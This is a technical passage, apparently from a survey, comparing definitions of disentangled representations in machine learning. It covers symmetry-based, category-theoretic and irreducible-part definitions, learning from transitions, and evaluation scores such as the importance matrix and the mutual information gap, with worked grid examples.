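With ten columns, this multiplication turns the first circle by 36°. The state (3, 7, 2) has the angles 108°, 252° and 72°, and a step to the right changes only the first, to 144°. In real coordinates, the first part changes from (−0.31, 0.95) to (−0.81, 0.59). The step from column 9 to column 0 is the same turn of 36°, from 324° to 360°, so the edge of the grid needs no special rule. The code has six real coordinates that form three planes, and each kind of shift rotates one plane.

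Trained networks sometimes learn features of this kind. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) cites experiments in which networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as columns do here, consistently learned trigonometric features. Tonnaer and colleagues tested common disentanglement methods based on variational autoencoders on data with rotational symmetries and found that most did not produce linearly disentangled codes. The autoencoder that Higgins and colleagues trained on the grid scene moved its coordinates along straight lines, so it approximated only the plain definition.

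### Equivariant but still entangled

For a code that is equivariant but not disentangled, take a grid with nine columns and nine rows, and encode the object's position as

(u, v) = (e^(2πi(x+y)/9), e^(2πi(x−y)/9)).

This code loses no information about the position. The product uv is e^(2πi·2x/9), and its fifth power is e^(2πi·10x/9), which equals e^(2πix/9) because 10x and x differ by a multiple of nine. This gives the column, and the quotient u/v gives the row in the same way. The code is also equivariant, with a linear action. A column step turns both circles by 40°, and a row step turns the first by 40° and the second by −40°.

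Column steps and row steps each turn both circles, so neither circle belongs to columns or rows alone. No other choice of subspaces would separate rows from columns either. A row part would have to stay unchanged under column steps, so for any given row it would have the same value in all nine columns. But the nine codes for that row are evenly spaced around both circles, so they average to zero, and the shared value must be zero too. By the same argument, the column part would always be zero. The two parts together could not represent the position, so the code fails both the plain and the linear definition.

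This example needs odd numbers of columns and rows. On the ten-by-ten grid, the cells (0, 0) and (5, 5) would have the same code, and the 100 positions would share only 50 codes.

| Code for a position on the nine-by-nine grid | Invariant to shifts | Equivariant | Keeps the position | One part for each kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same value everywhere | yes | yes | no | yes, trivially |
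| Whether the object is in columns 0 to 4 | no | no | no | no |
| (e^(2πi(x+y)/9), e^(2πi(x−y)/9)) | no | yes | yes | no |
| (e^(2πix/9), e^(2πiy/9)) | no | yes | yes | yes |

The code in the first row is equivariant because invariance is a special case of equivariance. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant map as an equivariant map for which every transformation leaves the code unchanged.

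Methods for learning codes often aim for either equivariance or a code divided into parts, but not both. According to *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025), equivariant methods transform the whole code uniformly, whereas existing disentanglement methods divide the code without considering how particular transformations should act on it.

### Parts that do not line up with the coordinates

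Now suppose the object moves on an unbounded plane and its code is (x + y, x − y). Moving it a units to the right adds (a, a) to the code, and moving it b units up adds (b, −b). Every code can be written as

(x + y, x − y) = x(1, 1) + y(1, −1).

One part is the line through (1, 1) and the other is the line through (1, −1). Horizontal moves change only the first part and vertical moves change only the second, so the code satisfies the plain definition. But each coordinate depends on both factors, so the code satisfies neither reading of "one coordinate, one factor".

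The diagonal code (column + row, column − row, hue) on the wrapped grid also satisfies the plain definition. It uses ordinary sums, so when the object moves off the right edge and its column changes from 9 to 0, the code still moves along the direction (1, 1, 0). The circular version in the table fails because column steps move the code within a different plane for each row.

Higgins and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of axes open. They allow the horizontal and vertical parts to be rotated relative to the coordinate axes, and a colour part to use either one hue coordinate or three for red, green and blue. This reverses the earlier conclusion about the rotated Gaussian code, which mixed position and brightness. The symmetry definition counts that code as disentangled if the two groups are changes of position and changes of brightness, each shifting its factor along a line.

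Whether rotating the axes matters depends on what one wants to claim about a code. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that claims about how a model represents a feature must specify which transformations merely redescribe the representation. Allowing more transformations leaves fewer properties to make claims about, but if one allows too few, one can mistake an accident of the coordinates for a property of the representation. A later layer of a network can multiply the code by any matrix, so it can use a rotated code as easily as an aligned one. But people who inspect coordinates one at a time, or who want to change one factor by adjusting one coordinate, have good reason to insist on alignment.

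The same freedom appears in results on learning. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a learner recovers a group's linear action up to an invertible matrix L. If the true action of g is the matrix R(g), the learned one is L R(g) L⁻¹. When the true action splits into separate subspaces, so does the learned one, because L maps each true subspace to a learned one. The theorem does not guarantee that the learned subspaces align with the coordinates, so a user would still have to find them.

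### No reference to how often states occur

The three conditions must hold for every state, no matter how often it occurs. Suppose the object in the ten-by-ten grid spends 90% of its time evenly across the ten cells where column and row are equal, and the other 10% evenly across the remaining 90 cells. Column and row then share about 2.5 bits of information, out of a possible 3.3. The code (column, row, hue) fails the independence test badly, but it is still disentangled in the symmetry sense because a step to the right changes only the column.

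Independence does not guarantee this kind of disentanglement either. One code consists of the last digits of column + row + hue, column + 2 × row + hue, and column + row + 2 × hue. Its coordinates are independent when all states are equally likely. But the three digits wrap from 9 to 0 at different times, so a column step sometimes adds (1, 1, 1), sometimes (1, −9, 1) and sometimes (1, 1, −9). These three directions span the whole space, which leaves no separate part for rows or hues.

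Higgins and colleagues left out frequencies because an agent that moves around and acts on objects does not receive its observations as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Earlier methods usually assumed that images were drawn this way, and looked for statistically independent factors in the distribution.

The definition does restrict which states are possible. Because the group acts on W, transforming a possible state must give another possible state. Column shifts and row shifts can move any position to every other combination of column and row. Among states that the transformations connect, the definition therefore implies the independent-support condition, under which every combination of values can occur, however rarely.

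### Modularity, completeness and explicitness

Higgins and colleagues compared their definition with the three older properties. They keep modularity but replace "factors" with the separate groups of transformations, so at most one group affects each part of the code. This rules out some separations that people might expect. For instance, rotations of an object about different axes don't commute, so the same part of the code has to represent them all.

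The definition does not require completeness, meaning one coordinate per factor. For example, in the linear code for the grid scene, each factor takes up two coordinates.

Higgins and colleagues divide explicitness into two requirements. The first is that the code captures information about all the factors, and they say their definition agrees with this, relative to the chosen decomposition of the group. The second is that a linear readout can recover the factors, which the plain version of their definition does not require.

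Even the linear version does not guarantee that a factor's value can be read out linearly, because it requires only the *transformations* to be linear. In the circular code, a linear function of cos θ and sin θ rises and falls as the object moves across the grid, so it can't equal the column number. A linear test can still identify any single column, because a straight line can separate each of the ten points on the circle from the rest.

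### A comparison in the language of category theory

The conditions do not guarantee that a code captures all the factors. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) found this gap in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, where they compared several definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. Their central concept is the *product*, an object with several components that can each be extracted separately.

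The first definitions use ordinary sets and functions. Let m be the function that takes a list of factor values to its code. The code is modular if m consists of separate functions, one from each factor to its own part of the code. It is explicit if some decoder h, not necessarily linear, recovers the factors, so that h(m(y)) = y for every list of factor values y.

| Code | Modular | Explicit | Each factor readable from its own part |
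|---|---|---|---|
| The same value for every input | yes | no | no |
| A rotation that mixes the factors | no | yes | no |
| A full copy of all factors in every part | no | yes | yes |
| One factor in each part | yes | yes | yes |

Being able to read each factor from its own part is not enough, because every part may also carry all the other factors, as in the third code. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if a code is both modular and explicit, each factor can be read from its own part (Theorem 4). They therefore argue that modularity and explicitness should define disentanglement.

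They distinguish two ways a code can lack completeness. They want to exclude codes in which one part's factor can be recovered from another part, but they consider it mostly harmless for a part to consist of several smaller pieces.

To compare this with the symmetry definition, Zhang and Sugiyama replace sets with sets on which transformations act, and functions with equivariant maps. Their product-based definition then includes the one by Higgins and colleagues as a special case. The requirement that each group change only its own part corresponds to modularity. None of the three conditions corresponds to explicitness, so a code that gives every state the same value satisfies all three.

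Even if every part must respond to its group, a code can still lose information about the state. On the ten-by-ten grid, a code could record only whether the column, row and hue are odd or even, writing odd as −1 and even as 1. Each step multiplies exactly one of the three entries by −1, so the code satisfies even the linear definition, although it has only eight values for 1,000 states.

Zhang and Sugiyama propose two fixes. The weaker one requires the action on the code to be *faithful*, meaning that different transformations have different effects. The action on the odd-or-even code isn't faithful, because shifting by two columns has the same effect on it as not shifting. But a code with a faithful action could still omit the object's shape, because no shift changes the shape. The stronger fix directly requires explicitness, in the form of an equivariant decoder that recovers the factors.

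The same approach reveals a weakness in definitions based on mutual information between factors and codes. These definitions assume a fixed distribution of factors, and Zhang and Sugiyama warn that they may be inadequate when it changes after training. They also restate Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem in categorical terms: the distributions of the separate parts do not determine their joint distribution.

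Other work uses category theory to restate or extend the symmetry definition. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes a disentangled code as a set of variables, each with its own reversible transformations. Allowing only linear maps between vector spaces turns the plain definition into the linear one. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, extend the equivariance and disentangling conditions to transformations that don't form a group. For example, if the grid had walls instead of wrapping around, a step to the right would leave an object in the last column where it was. No transformation could always undo that step, because objects from the last two columns would end up in the same place.

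### Irreducible parts

Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, used group theory to define disentangling. They based the definition on a principle from physics, which they call Weyl's principle. Under this principle, it makes no sense to treat coordinates as separate quantities if a transformation mixes them. A change of basis may reveal subspaces that every transformation maps to themselves, and a vector's components in those subspaces can count as separate. Dividing the subspaces until none can be divided further gives the *irreducible* parts.

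A ring of three pixels is a simple example. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes (p₀, p₁, p₂) to (p₂, p₀, p₁). The average brightness stays the same, so it forms one irreducible part. The differences between the pixels form a plane, which the shift rotates by 120°. This rotation maps no line in the plane to itself, so the plane is the other irreducible part.

This decomposition breaks up the effect of a single group, the group of shifts. Higgins and colleagues instead assign parts to different groups, and with only one group they would accept the whole picture as one part. The definitions can also disagree the other way. The circular code (u, v) consists of two planes that the shifts rotate, and neither plane can be divided further, so the code is fully disentangled according to Cohen and Welling. It is entangled according to Higgins and colleagues because columns and rows both affect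 its first entry, e^(2πix/9) · e^(2πiy/9), and the linear definition excludes such products.

*Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) connects the two approaches through the *isotypic decomposition*, which groups irreducible parts of the same type into one subspace. It presents the decomposition as the theoretical foundation of disentangled representations and as a generalisation of the 2018 definition.

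*Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) also connects irreducible parts to statistics. Suppose the data consist of one pattern on a circle, rotated by a random angle θ. The irreducible parts are the pattern's Fourier coefficients, and the rotation multiplies the kth coefficient by e^(ikθ). If every angle is equally likely, the correlation between coefficients k and l depends on the average of e^(i(k−l)θ), which is zero unless k = l. Cohen and Welling proved a general version of this result for compact groups, which include all finite groups and the rotation groups (Theorem 1).

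The coefficients are uncorrelated but far from independent. The second turns exactly twice as fast as the first, so if both are nonzero and the pattern is known, the first determines the second. The result also requires all transformations to be equally likely. Cohen and Welling acknowledged that this is unrealistic, since photographs show more faces upright than upside down. They regarded decorrelation and independence as "surrogate objectives" for structural properties such as irreducibility.

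### Pictures that are symmetric themselves

Some researchers keep equivariance but reject the requirement that each factor have its own subspace. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) proved in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* that when a finite group acts on images, no continuous encoder can split every image's code into one part that records only its position and another that records everything else (Theorem 1).

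On the three-pixel ring, most pictures have three different shifted versions, so the position part needs three values. An entirely black picture looks the same after every shift, so it has only one version and can't match the three values. Pictures that are almost symmetric also cause a problem. If one corner of an equilateral triangle has a tiny mark, turning the triangle by 120° barely changes the image, but the position part has to change substantially. The encoder's output would have to jump between nearly identical images, which ordinary neural networks can't do because they compute continuous functions.

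Bouchacourt and colleagues also tested this kind of separation with supervision. They gave an autoencoder the angle by which each image had been rotated and made the rotation act on only two coordinates of its code. This worked for some handwritten digits but failed for others. When they trained the autoencoder on 2,000 simple shapes in every orientation, it replaced many of them with a different, stereotyped shape. They could not rule out that a larger model with more training would do better, but their theorem shows that it could not succeed perfectly.

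The theorem relies on a stricter requirement than the three conditions of Higgins and colleagues. For the group of shifts alone, the raw values of the three pixels already satisfy those conditions, because shifts leave the average brightness unchanged and rotate the plane of differences. But the plane also contains the strength of the contrast, not position alone.

Marchetti and colleagues separate an object's class from its pose, but they assume that every transformation except doing nothing changes every data point, which excludes the black picture. Under this assumption, each data point corresponds to exactly one pair of class and pose. If the group of transformations is a direct product, the pose splits into one part for each group in the product, as Higgins and colleagues require.

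Bouchacourt and colleagues propose changing the definition instead. They call a code disentangled if it is equivariant and each kind of transformation has its own operator, even if every operator acts on the whole code. This definition allows transformations that do not commute. It also makes the circular code (u, v) disentangled, with one operator for column shifts and another for row shifts. However, a program that needs only the column would still have to read both halves of the code.

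## Which symmetries count, and how they can be learned

Under the equivariance definition, a code is disentangled relative to a group of transformations that someone has already split into a product of smaller groups. The definition doesn't specify which transformations to include, how to split the group, or how a learner could discover what each transformation does.

### Turns about three axes

Under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, a code can't have a separate part for turns about each of three axes, even though pilots describe an aircraft's orientation by its heading, pitch and roll. This is because the result depends on the order of the turns. Suppose an arrow points up, the x axis points right and the y axis points forward. A quarter-turn about x tips the arrow backward, and a quarter-turn about y then leaves it there, because it lies along the y axis. In the opposite order,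 the turn about y tips the arrow to the right, and the turn about x leaves it there.

If turns about x changed only one part of the code and turns about y changed only another, both orders would give the same final code, even though they leave the arrow pointing in different directions. The code would lose all information about orientation, because the group of three-dimensional rotations, SO(3), is *simple*. This implies that if two different rotations always have the same effect on a code, no rotation has any effect on it.

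Higgins and colleagues accept this result and assign all rotations to a single part. That part can still be separate from colour, because turning an object and then repainting it gives the same result as repainting it first.

Many people would still call heading, pitch and roll three factors, and a dataset's maker could list them that way. A code that returned these three numbers would satisfy both readings of "one coordinate, one factor", because each number can change while the others stay fixed. But it would fail the symmetry definition, because a turn about a fixed horizontal axis generally changes all three.

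### Several ways to split one group

A product group can often be decomposed in more than one way. In the grid scene, column shifts and row shifts can count as two groups or as a single group of moves. A code with one undivided part for position and another for hue is disentangled if the shifts count as a single group, but entangled if they count as two. Higgins and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because some tasks need less detail than others.

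Other splits are less familiar. Suppose the hue scale has six steps. The shifts by 0 and 3 form the group C₂, the shifts by 0, 2 and 4 form C₃, and every shift combines one from each. A shift of 1, for example, is a shift of 3 followed by a shift of 4. The group C₆ is therefore the product of C₂ and C₃, and a code can have a separate part for each.

| Hue | Colour | Part changed only by C₂ | Part changed only by C₃ |
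|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | primary | red–cyan pair |
| 1 | yellow | mixture | yellow–blue pair |
| 2 | green | primary | green–magenta pair |
| 3 | cyan | mixture | red–cyan pair |
| 4 | blue | primary | yellow–blue pair |
| 5 | magenta | mixture | green–magenta pair |

A shift of 3 replaces a colour with its opposite, which switches between primary colours of light and mixtures but keeps the same pair of opposites. A shift of 2 or 4 changes the pair but keeps the type (primary or mixture). The definition therefore allows two "colour factors" where most people would see one.

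Higgins and colleagues made the same point with a group of four shifts, but that example is mistaken. A group of four can only split into C₂ × C₂, in which repeating any transformation undoes it, whereas a one-step shift around a loop of four takes four repetitions to return to the start. They also suggested that such splits exist whenever the number of shifts isn't prime, but a cyclic group splits only if at least two different primes divide its size. The shifts of a ten-column grid therefore split into C₂ and C₅, while those of a nine-column grid don't split, although nine isn't prime.

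A group can also have a decomposition that mixes factors. Suppose an object can be in any of ten columns and have any of ten hues. One subgroup moves the object to the right and advances its hue by one for every column moved, and the other changes only the hue. Their product contains every combination of moves and recolourings. The matching code is (column, hue − column), with the difference taken modulo 10. The combined move changes only the first coordinate, and recolouring changes only the second. But moving the object without recolouring it changes both, so most people would call the code entangled.

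#### The appeal to natural decompositions

To exclude such cases, Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world determines a "natural" decomposition, such as the split into position and colour. They suggest that an agent could discover this decomposition through *active perception*, by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. Gravity, for example, could help an agent to separate vertical from horizontal movement. They leave finding a decomposition to future work and assume that a useful one is given.

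Some of the evidence an agent could collect this way doesn't depend on human opinion, but it may not settle the question. For example, gravity makes up different from sideways, but it gives no reason to choose north–south and east–west over any other pair of perpendicular horizontal directions. The evidence also depends on what the agent can do, so a machine that sprays objects as it moves them would have reason to adopt the mixed decomposition. In practice a researcher chooses the transformations and the split, so the definition still relies on human judgement, but about transformations instead of factors.

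### What still images leave out

Even when the group and its decomposition are settled, a learner still has to find out what each transformation does to each state. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that unordered still images can't provide this information. In their example, an object can be red, green or blue, and a transformation changes it to the next colour. In one world the colours run red, green, blue and back to red, and in another they run red, blue, green. The two worlds have the same states and the same group, and they can produce the same images. Suppose a code numbers red, green and blue as 0, 1 and 2, and represents the transformation as adding 1 modulo 3. This is correct in the first world but wrong in the second, where the transformation turns red into blue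 and so should change 0 to 2.

According to their Theorem 1, any code that fits one world, together with its rule for transformations, fails in other worlds that could have produced the same images. The argument resembles Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, in which two models also produce identical data. Theorem 1's minimum number of alternative worlds is too high. For the three colours it gives 3! − 1 = 5, but a loop of three colours can run in only two directions, which leaves one alternative, enough for the theorem's conclusion.

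The colour example shows that images don't determine the rule, but the same numbering works in both worlds because a step in the second can be represented as adding 2. The mixed decomposition shows that still images can't determine which code is disentangled either. Suppose one transformation moves the object right in the first world, but moves it right and advances its hue in the second. Another transformation advances the hue alone in both worlds. Both worlds contain the same pictures, but (column, hue) is disentangled in the first and (column, hue − column) is disentangled in the second.

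A method with suitable biases can still find a good code from single images. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on unordered pictures of an object on a grid whose opposite edges connect, and the two coordinates of its code approximately matched the object's position. They then trained a second network on *transitions*, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image, and it learned how each action changes the code, including the jump from one edge of the grid to the other.

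### Learning a linear code from transitions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also wanted the actions on the code to be linear, and argued that two real dimensions are too few for this. They claim in Theorem 2 that any two-dimensional, linearly disentangled code of the wrapped grid must be constant. Their proof comes down to finding a real number a with a²ᴺ = 1, where N is the width of the grid. They conclude that a = 1, but a = −1 is also a solution. When N is even, this value gives an odd-or-even code like the one in the previous section, which is linear and disentangled but not constant.

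The result holds for codes that keep the object's exact position, if the grid has at least three columns and three rows. Columns and rows then each need two dimensions, as in the circular code, for a total of four.

An ordinary variational autoencoder with four coordinates did not find this code, because it used only two of them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues therefore designed *Forward-VAE*, which gives each action a its own matrix A(a). If zₜ is the code of the current image and zₜ₊₁ that of the next, training adds the penalty

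(A(aₜ)zₜ − zₜ₊₁)²

to the usual objective, so that multiplying by the matrix predicts the next code. The learned matrices closely matched the ideal rotations, with each action turning one circle by about 60°.

However, the designers had built the separation into these matrices by allowing each one to change only two of the four coordinates, one pair for horizontal moves and the other for vertical moves. When they let the network learn every entry of the matrices from the transitions, the code was still linear and equivariant but no longer disentangled.

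To test whether such codes are useful, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the action from the codes before and after it. With enough data and a powerful enough classifier, accuracy was perfect for every code, including one from an ordinary autoencoder. The two-coordinate disentangled code did best when data were scarce, and the linear code did best when the classifier was weak. These advantages were small, and the test used only one simple environment.

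### Separate operators instead of separate parts

The topological objection by Bouchacourt and colleagues still applies when transitions are available. Their theorem rules out a perfect split between position or angle and everything else, and their experiments suggest that the problem appears as soon as a dataset contains several kinds of object. They trained three kinds of variational autoencoder on rotated images of the handwritten digit 4, and in each model one coordinate mostly tracked the rotation, but none did when they included all ten digits. With all ten digits, the changes caused by rotation also didn't stay within a small subspace, so choosing different axes for the code would not have helped.

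Their remedy gives each transformation its own *operator*, a rule for changing the whole code. For transformations that repeat after K steps, they use a *shift operator*, which divides the code into blocks of K numbers and moves every number one place along its block, with the last number returning to the front. For example, the code for a picture made of a ring of three pixels can be the three brightness values. Shifting the picture moves each value one place along. If the picture is entirely black, its code is (0, 0, 0), and shifting changes neither the picture nor the code, so the encoder does not have to jump.

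Bouchacourt and colleagues used group theory to prove that a reversible linear encoder can produce such a code for any repeating linear transformation that leaves no pixel in place, such as a wrapped shift by whole pixels. In their experiments, a linear autoencoder with this operator learned to rotate 2,000 simple shapes, but the same autoencoder failed when rotation could change only two coordinates. A version that received pairs of images without the angle between them did almost as well. Another version combined rotations with horizontal and vertical shifts, even though rotations and shifts don't commute. The same approach would allow separate operators for turns about three axes, which the original definition excludes.

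This remedy gives up separate parts and also puts few constraints on the code. Raw pixels already satisfy the new definition for shifts, because a horizontal shift rearranges the pixels in one way and a vertical shift in another. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that operators could act directly on images, but argue that an encoder can simplify the operators or remove useless information.

### Factors without a group

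Some changes don't belong to any group. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of eating an item, which an agent may be unable to reverse. Dean and colleagues worked out exactly when an agent's actions form a group that acts on the world. Two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- The agent can perform every action in every state.
- Every action has an inverse that undoes it from every state.

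The second condition is stricter than reversibility. In a grid with a wall, a step to the right undoes most steps to the left. But when the agent is just to the right of the wall, a step to the left leaves it in place, so undoing that step means staying put. The agent can reverse every action, but no single action reverses a step to the left from every position.

Small departures from a group can make the structure much more complicated. On a wrapped grid of two columns and two rows, Dean and colleagues counted four different transformations, including doing nothing. After they added one wall, sequences of moves had 26 different effects. The number rose to 59 when they made blocked moves unavailable instead of letting them do nothing. A block the agent can push or an item it can consume also breaks the group. Consuming the item moves the world into a new set of states, within which the agent's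 movements are still reversible. Dean and colleagues extended equivariance to such systems so that each separate part can have its own condition, but their extension is a mathematical framework, not a learning method.

An object's identity doesn't fit the group definition well either. Higgins and colleagues describe moves and recolourings as symmetries because they leave identity unchanged, but dSprites lists shape as one of its factors. One could invent a group that turns squares into ellipses, ellipses into hearts and hearts into squares, but nothing in the images favours that order over the reverse.

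Rotating a solid object is reversible, but the resulting change in a picture of it may not be, because the picture doesn't show the far side. Bouchacourt and colleagues exclude such rotations from their theory for this reason. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could solve this by looking at the object from another angle.

### Recent methods that learn from actions and pairs

Recent methods learn from changes or experiments instead of isolated images, but they differ in how much a researcher must specify beforehand. Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025) specify the most in *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*. A *world model* is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. In theirs, each action adds a learned amount to the current code, and coordinates that represent rotation wrap around like angles. The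 researchers choose which coordinates wrap around and which ones each action must leave unchanged. The model learns everything else, including how far each action turns the agent.

They tested it on VizDoom, a three-dimensional first-person game, and reduced each frame to one angle and two position coordinates. When the agent turned on the spot, the position coordinates stayed the same. The model ranked the correct next state first in 81% of test cases, compared with 59% for a similar model without the built-in structure. On a wrapped five-by-five grid, the figures were 96% and 56%. An earlier method that represents every feature by rotations scored 100% on the grid but only 18% on VizDoom, where some features have no such symmetry. These results measure how much knowing the symmetries in advance helps, not whether a model can discover them. The method assumes that the symmetries are exact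 and that each action has a predictable result.

*Equivariance by Contrast* requires no description of the group. It trains on pairs of images from before and after an action, grouped into batches in which every pair shares the same unknown action. The method encodes the images in a batch and fits the single matrix that best turns the "before" codes into the "after" codes. It then applies this matrix to the code of another image and trains the encoder so that the result is closer to the code of the correct "after" image than to the alternatives. This prediction fails if the matrix works only for the pairs used to fit it.

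On synthetic data, the method recovered the code and the action up to the linear map that its theorem leaves open, including for groups whose members don't commute. More than 99% of the variance was explained. On pictures of shapes that rotated and moved, its five best matches out of 20,000 included the correct "after" image in 99.9% of cases.

The method can separate what an action changes from what it preserves by requiring every matrix to leave certain coordinates unchanged. An object's shape and size could be identified from these coordinates with 74% accuracy, compared with almost 100% for a standard method trained to ignore the actions. Accuracy fell to about 20% as the number of different objects grew. A clean separation can be expected only if the part that changes has as few dimensions as possible, and there is no proof that the division is optimal. Rotation, horizontal movement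 and vertical movement are all represented together in the part that changes, without a separate subspace for each.

Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, separate factors by using "actions" that are experiments on a physical system. These actions are not symmetries, because weighing an object, for example, doesn't change its mass. Each experiment depends on some of the system's properties, and the learner must predict its outcome from a matching subset of the code's coordinates. A code is *minimal* if, among other conditions, the outcome of each experiment also determines the coordinates the experiment uses. This prevents the code from assigning an experiment coordinates it doesn't need.

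Their Theorem 1 shows that any two minimal codes agree on the coordinates that a given set of experiments has in common, up to a reversible transformation of those coordinates alone, provided that the sets of possible codes are convex. Suppose one experiment measures an object's weight, which depends on its mass m, and another measures the force on it in an electric field, which depends on its charge q. If the two experiments can be done separately, every minimal code separates mass from charge. If the electric measurement can only be done together with weighing, the code (m, m + q) is minimal as well as (m, q), because the combined experiment uses both coordinates in either code. The theorem then guarantees a separate coordinate only for mass.

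The researchers approximated minimal codes with a variational autoencoder that adds noise to the coordinates each experiment doesn't need. In a test with four factors and two experiments, the factor that both experiments used was almost completely separate from the others. Several of the remaining factors stayed mixed, as the theorem allows.

In another test, the network had to predict an object's path after a collision, which depends on its mass m, and its path in an electric field, which depends on its charge-to-mass ratio q/m. The network learned m and q/m instead of m and q. Each experiment then needs only one coordinate, whereas with m and q the electric experiment would need both. For an experiment that measured the electric force itself, q would be the better coordinate. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field as an uncontrolled disturbance, both paths depended on mass and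 charge, and each learned coordinate became a mixture of m and q.

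## One factor per coordinate, and the scores that test for it

Trained codes are rarely perfect, so researchers usually use a score between 0 and 1 to compare them. Researchers who rely on such a score in practice adopt its formula as a definition of disentanglement. Most of the common scores test some version of "one coordinate, one factor", and they need data with labelled factors.

### The importance matrix

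Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, evaluate an encoder in four steps:

1. Train the encoder on images with K known factors.
2. Encode each image, which gives L coordinates.
3. For each factor, train a readout that predicts it from all the coordinates.
4. Measure the prediction error, and how far the readouts depart from using one coordinate per factor.

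The last step uses an *importance matrix* R, whose entry Rᵢⱼ is the contribution of coordinate i to predicting factor j. For a linear readout, the entry is the size of the coordinate's weight, and lasso training pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the entry is the share of the trees' splits that use the coordinate. Eastwood and colleagues later scaled each column of the matrix to add up to 1.

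For example, let x, y and h be an object's column, row and hue, treated as independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the code is

c₁ = x, c₂ = y, c₃ = 0.8h − 0.6y.

A linear readout can get the column from c₁ alone and the row from c₂ alone, but it needs both c₂ and c₃ for the hue, because h = 0.75c₂ + 1.25c₃. The weights on c₂ and c₃ are 3/8 and 5/8 of their sum.

| | Column | Row | Hue |
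|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |

Here c₁ is clean, the hue is split between two coordinates, and c₂ is mixed because it helps to predict two factors.

The modularity score D (for "disentanglement") comes from the rows. Dividing each row by its total gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the score of coordinate i is 1 minus the entropy of its shares:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

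With logarithms to base K, Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Both c₁ and c₃ score 1. The shares of c₂ are 0.73 for row and 0.27 for hue, so it scores 0.47. The overall score, D, weights each coordinate by its share of the matrix's total, so that unused coordinates don't count. The weights are 0.33, 0.46 and 0.21, so D is about 0.76.

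Completeness comes from the columns in the same way:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ.

Column and row each score 1 and hue scores 0.40, for an average of 0.80. The prediction error provides a separate score for informativeness.

The matrix describes how to compute the factors from the code, which can differ from how the factors affect the code. In the example, c₂ responds only to the row, while c₃ responds to both row and hue. Under D, however, c₂ is the mixed coordinate, because changing it while c₃ stays fixed changes both the row and the hue. D therefore tests whether changing one coordinate changes only one factor. The interventional robustness score, which changes the factors instead, would penalize c₃.

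#### The choice of readout

The scores also depend on the readout. Eastwood and Williams measured D on pictures of a teapot that varied in five factors. With linear readouts, an ordinary variational autoencoder scored 0.67 and a β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, they scored 0.86 and 0.90, which reversed their order.

Eastwood and colleagues report a more extreme case on photographs of a robotic arm. Raw pixels had a D of 0.22 when the readout was a neural network and 0.84 when it was a random forest. With the random forest, a β-VAE's code had a D of only 0.39. Few people would call raw pixels disentangled. One likely reason for their high score is that when thousands of pixels are available, a forest rarely uses the same one for several factors.

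A value of D therefore means little without the details of its readout. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports using boosted decision trees and 10,000 training images, the same number as Locatello and colleagues used.

Eastwood and Williams described two cases in which their scores are unsuitable. Circular factors can lower completeness, and Gaussian factors can make disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, although informativeness is still valid.

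### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues wanted a score that needs no trained readout. For each factor, they find the two coordinates that carry the most information about it, c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎, and measure the difference between them:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(c₍₁₎; zⱼ) − I(c₍₂₎; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ).

H(zⱼ) is the factor's entropy, the most information any coordinate could carry about it. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) is 1 if each factor has one coordinate that determines it and no other coordinate carries information about it. If a rotation spreads a factor evenly over two coordinates, that factor's gap is zero.

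The gap tests completeness one factor at a time, so it can't detect a coordinate that holds two whole factors. *GDLAM* (2026), which evaluates codes for robot actions, therefore reports a modularity score alongside the gap. For codes whose parts span several coordinates, it pools the information within each part before calculating modularity for the parts.

The gap also penalises correlation between factors. In the pile of bananas, lemons and strawberries, the code that records shape and colour separately has a gap of 0.72, because each coordinate carries the full 1 bit about its own factor but also 0.28 bits about the other. Almudévar and Ortega object that the standard scores assume independent factors, which their own scores for minimality and sufficiency do not. They also note that scores computed by holding a factor fixed while the others vary, as in the original β-VAE work, mainly measure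 modularity, while those based on mutual information mainly measure completeness.

### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers who study identifiability more often use the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016). In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. Of these, 25 relied mainly on the MCC, two on the importance matrix and none on the mutual information gap.

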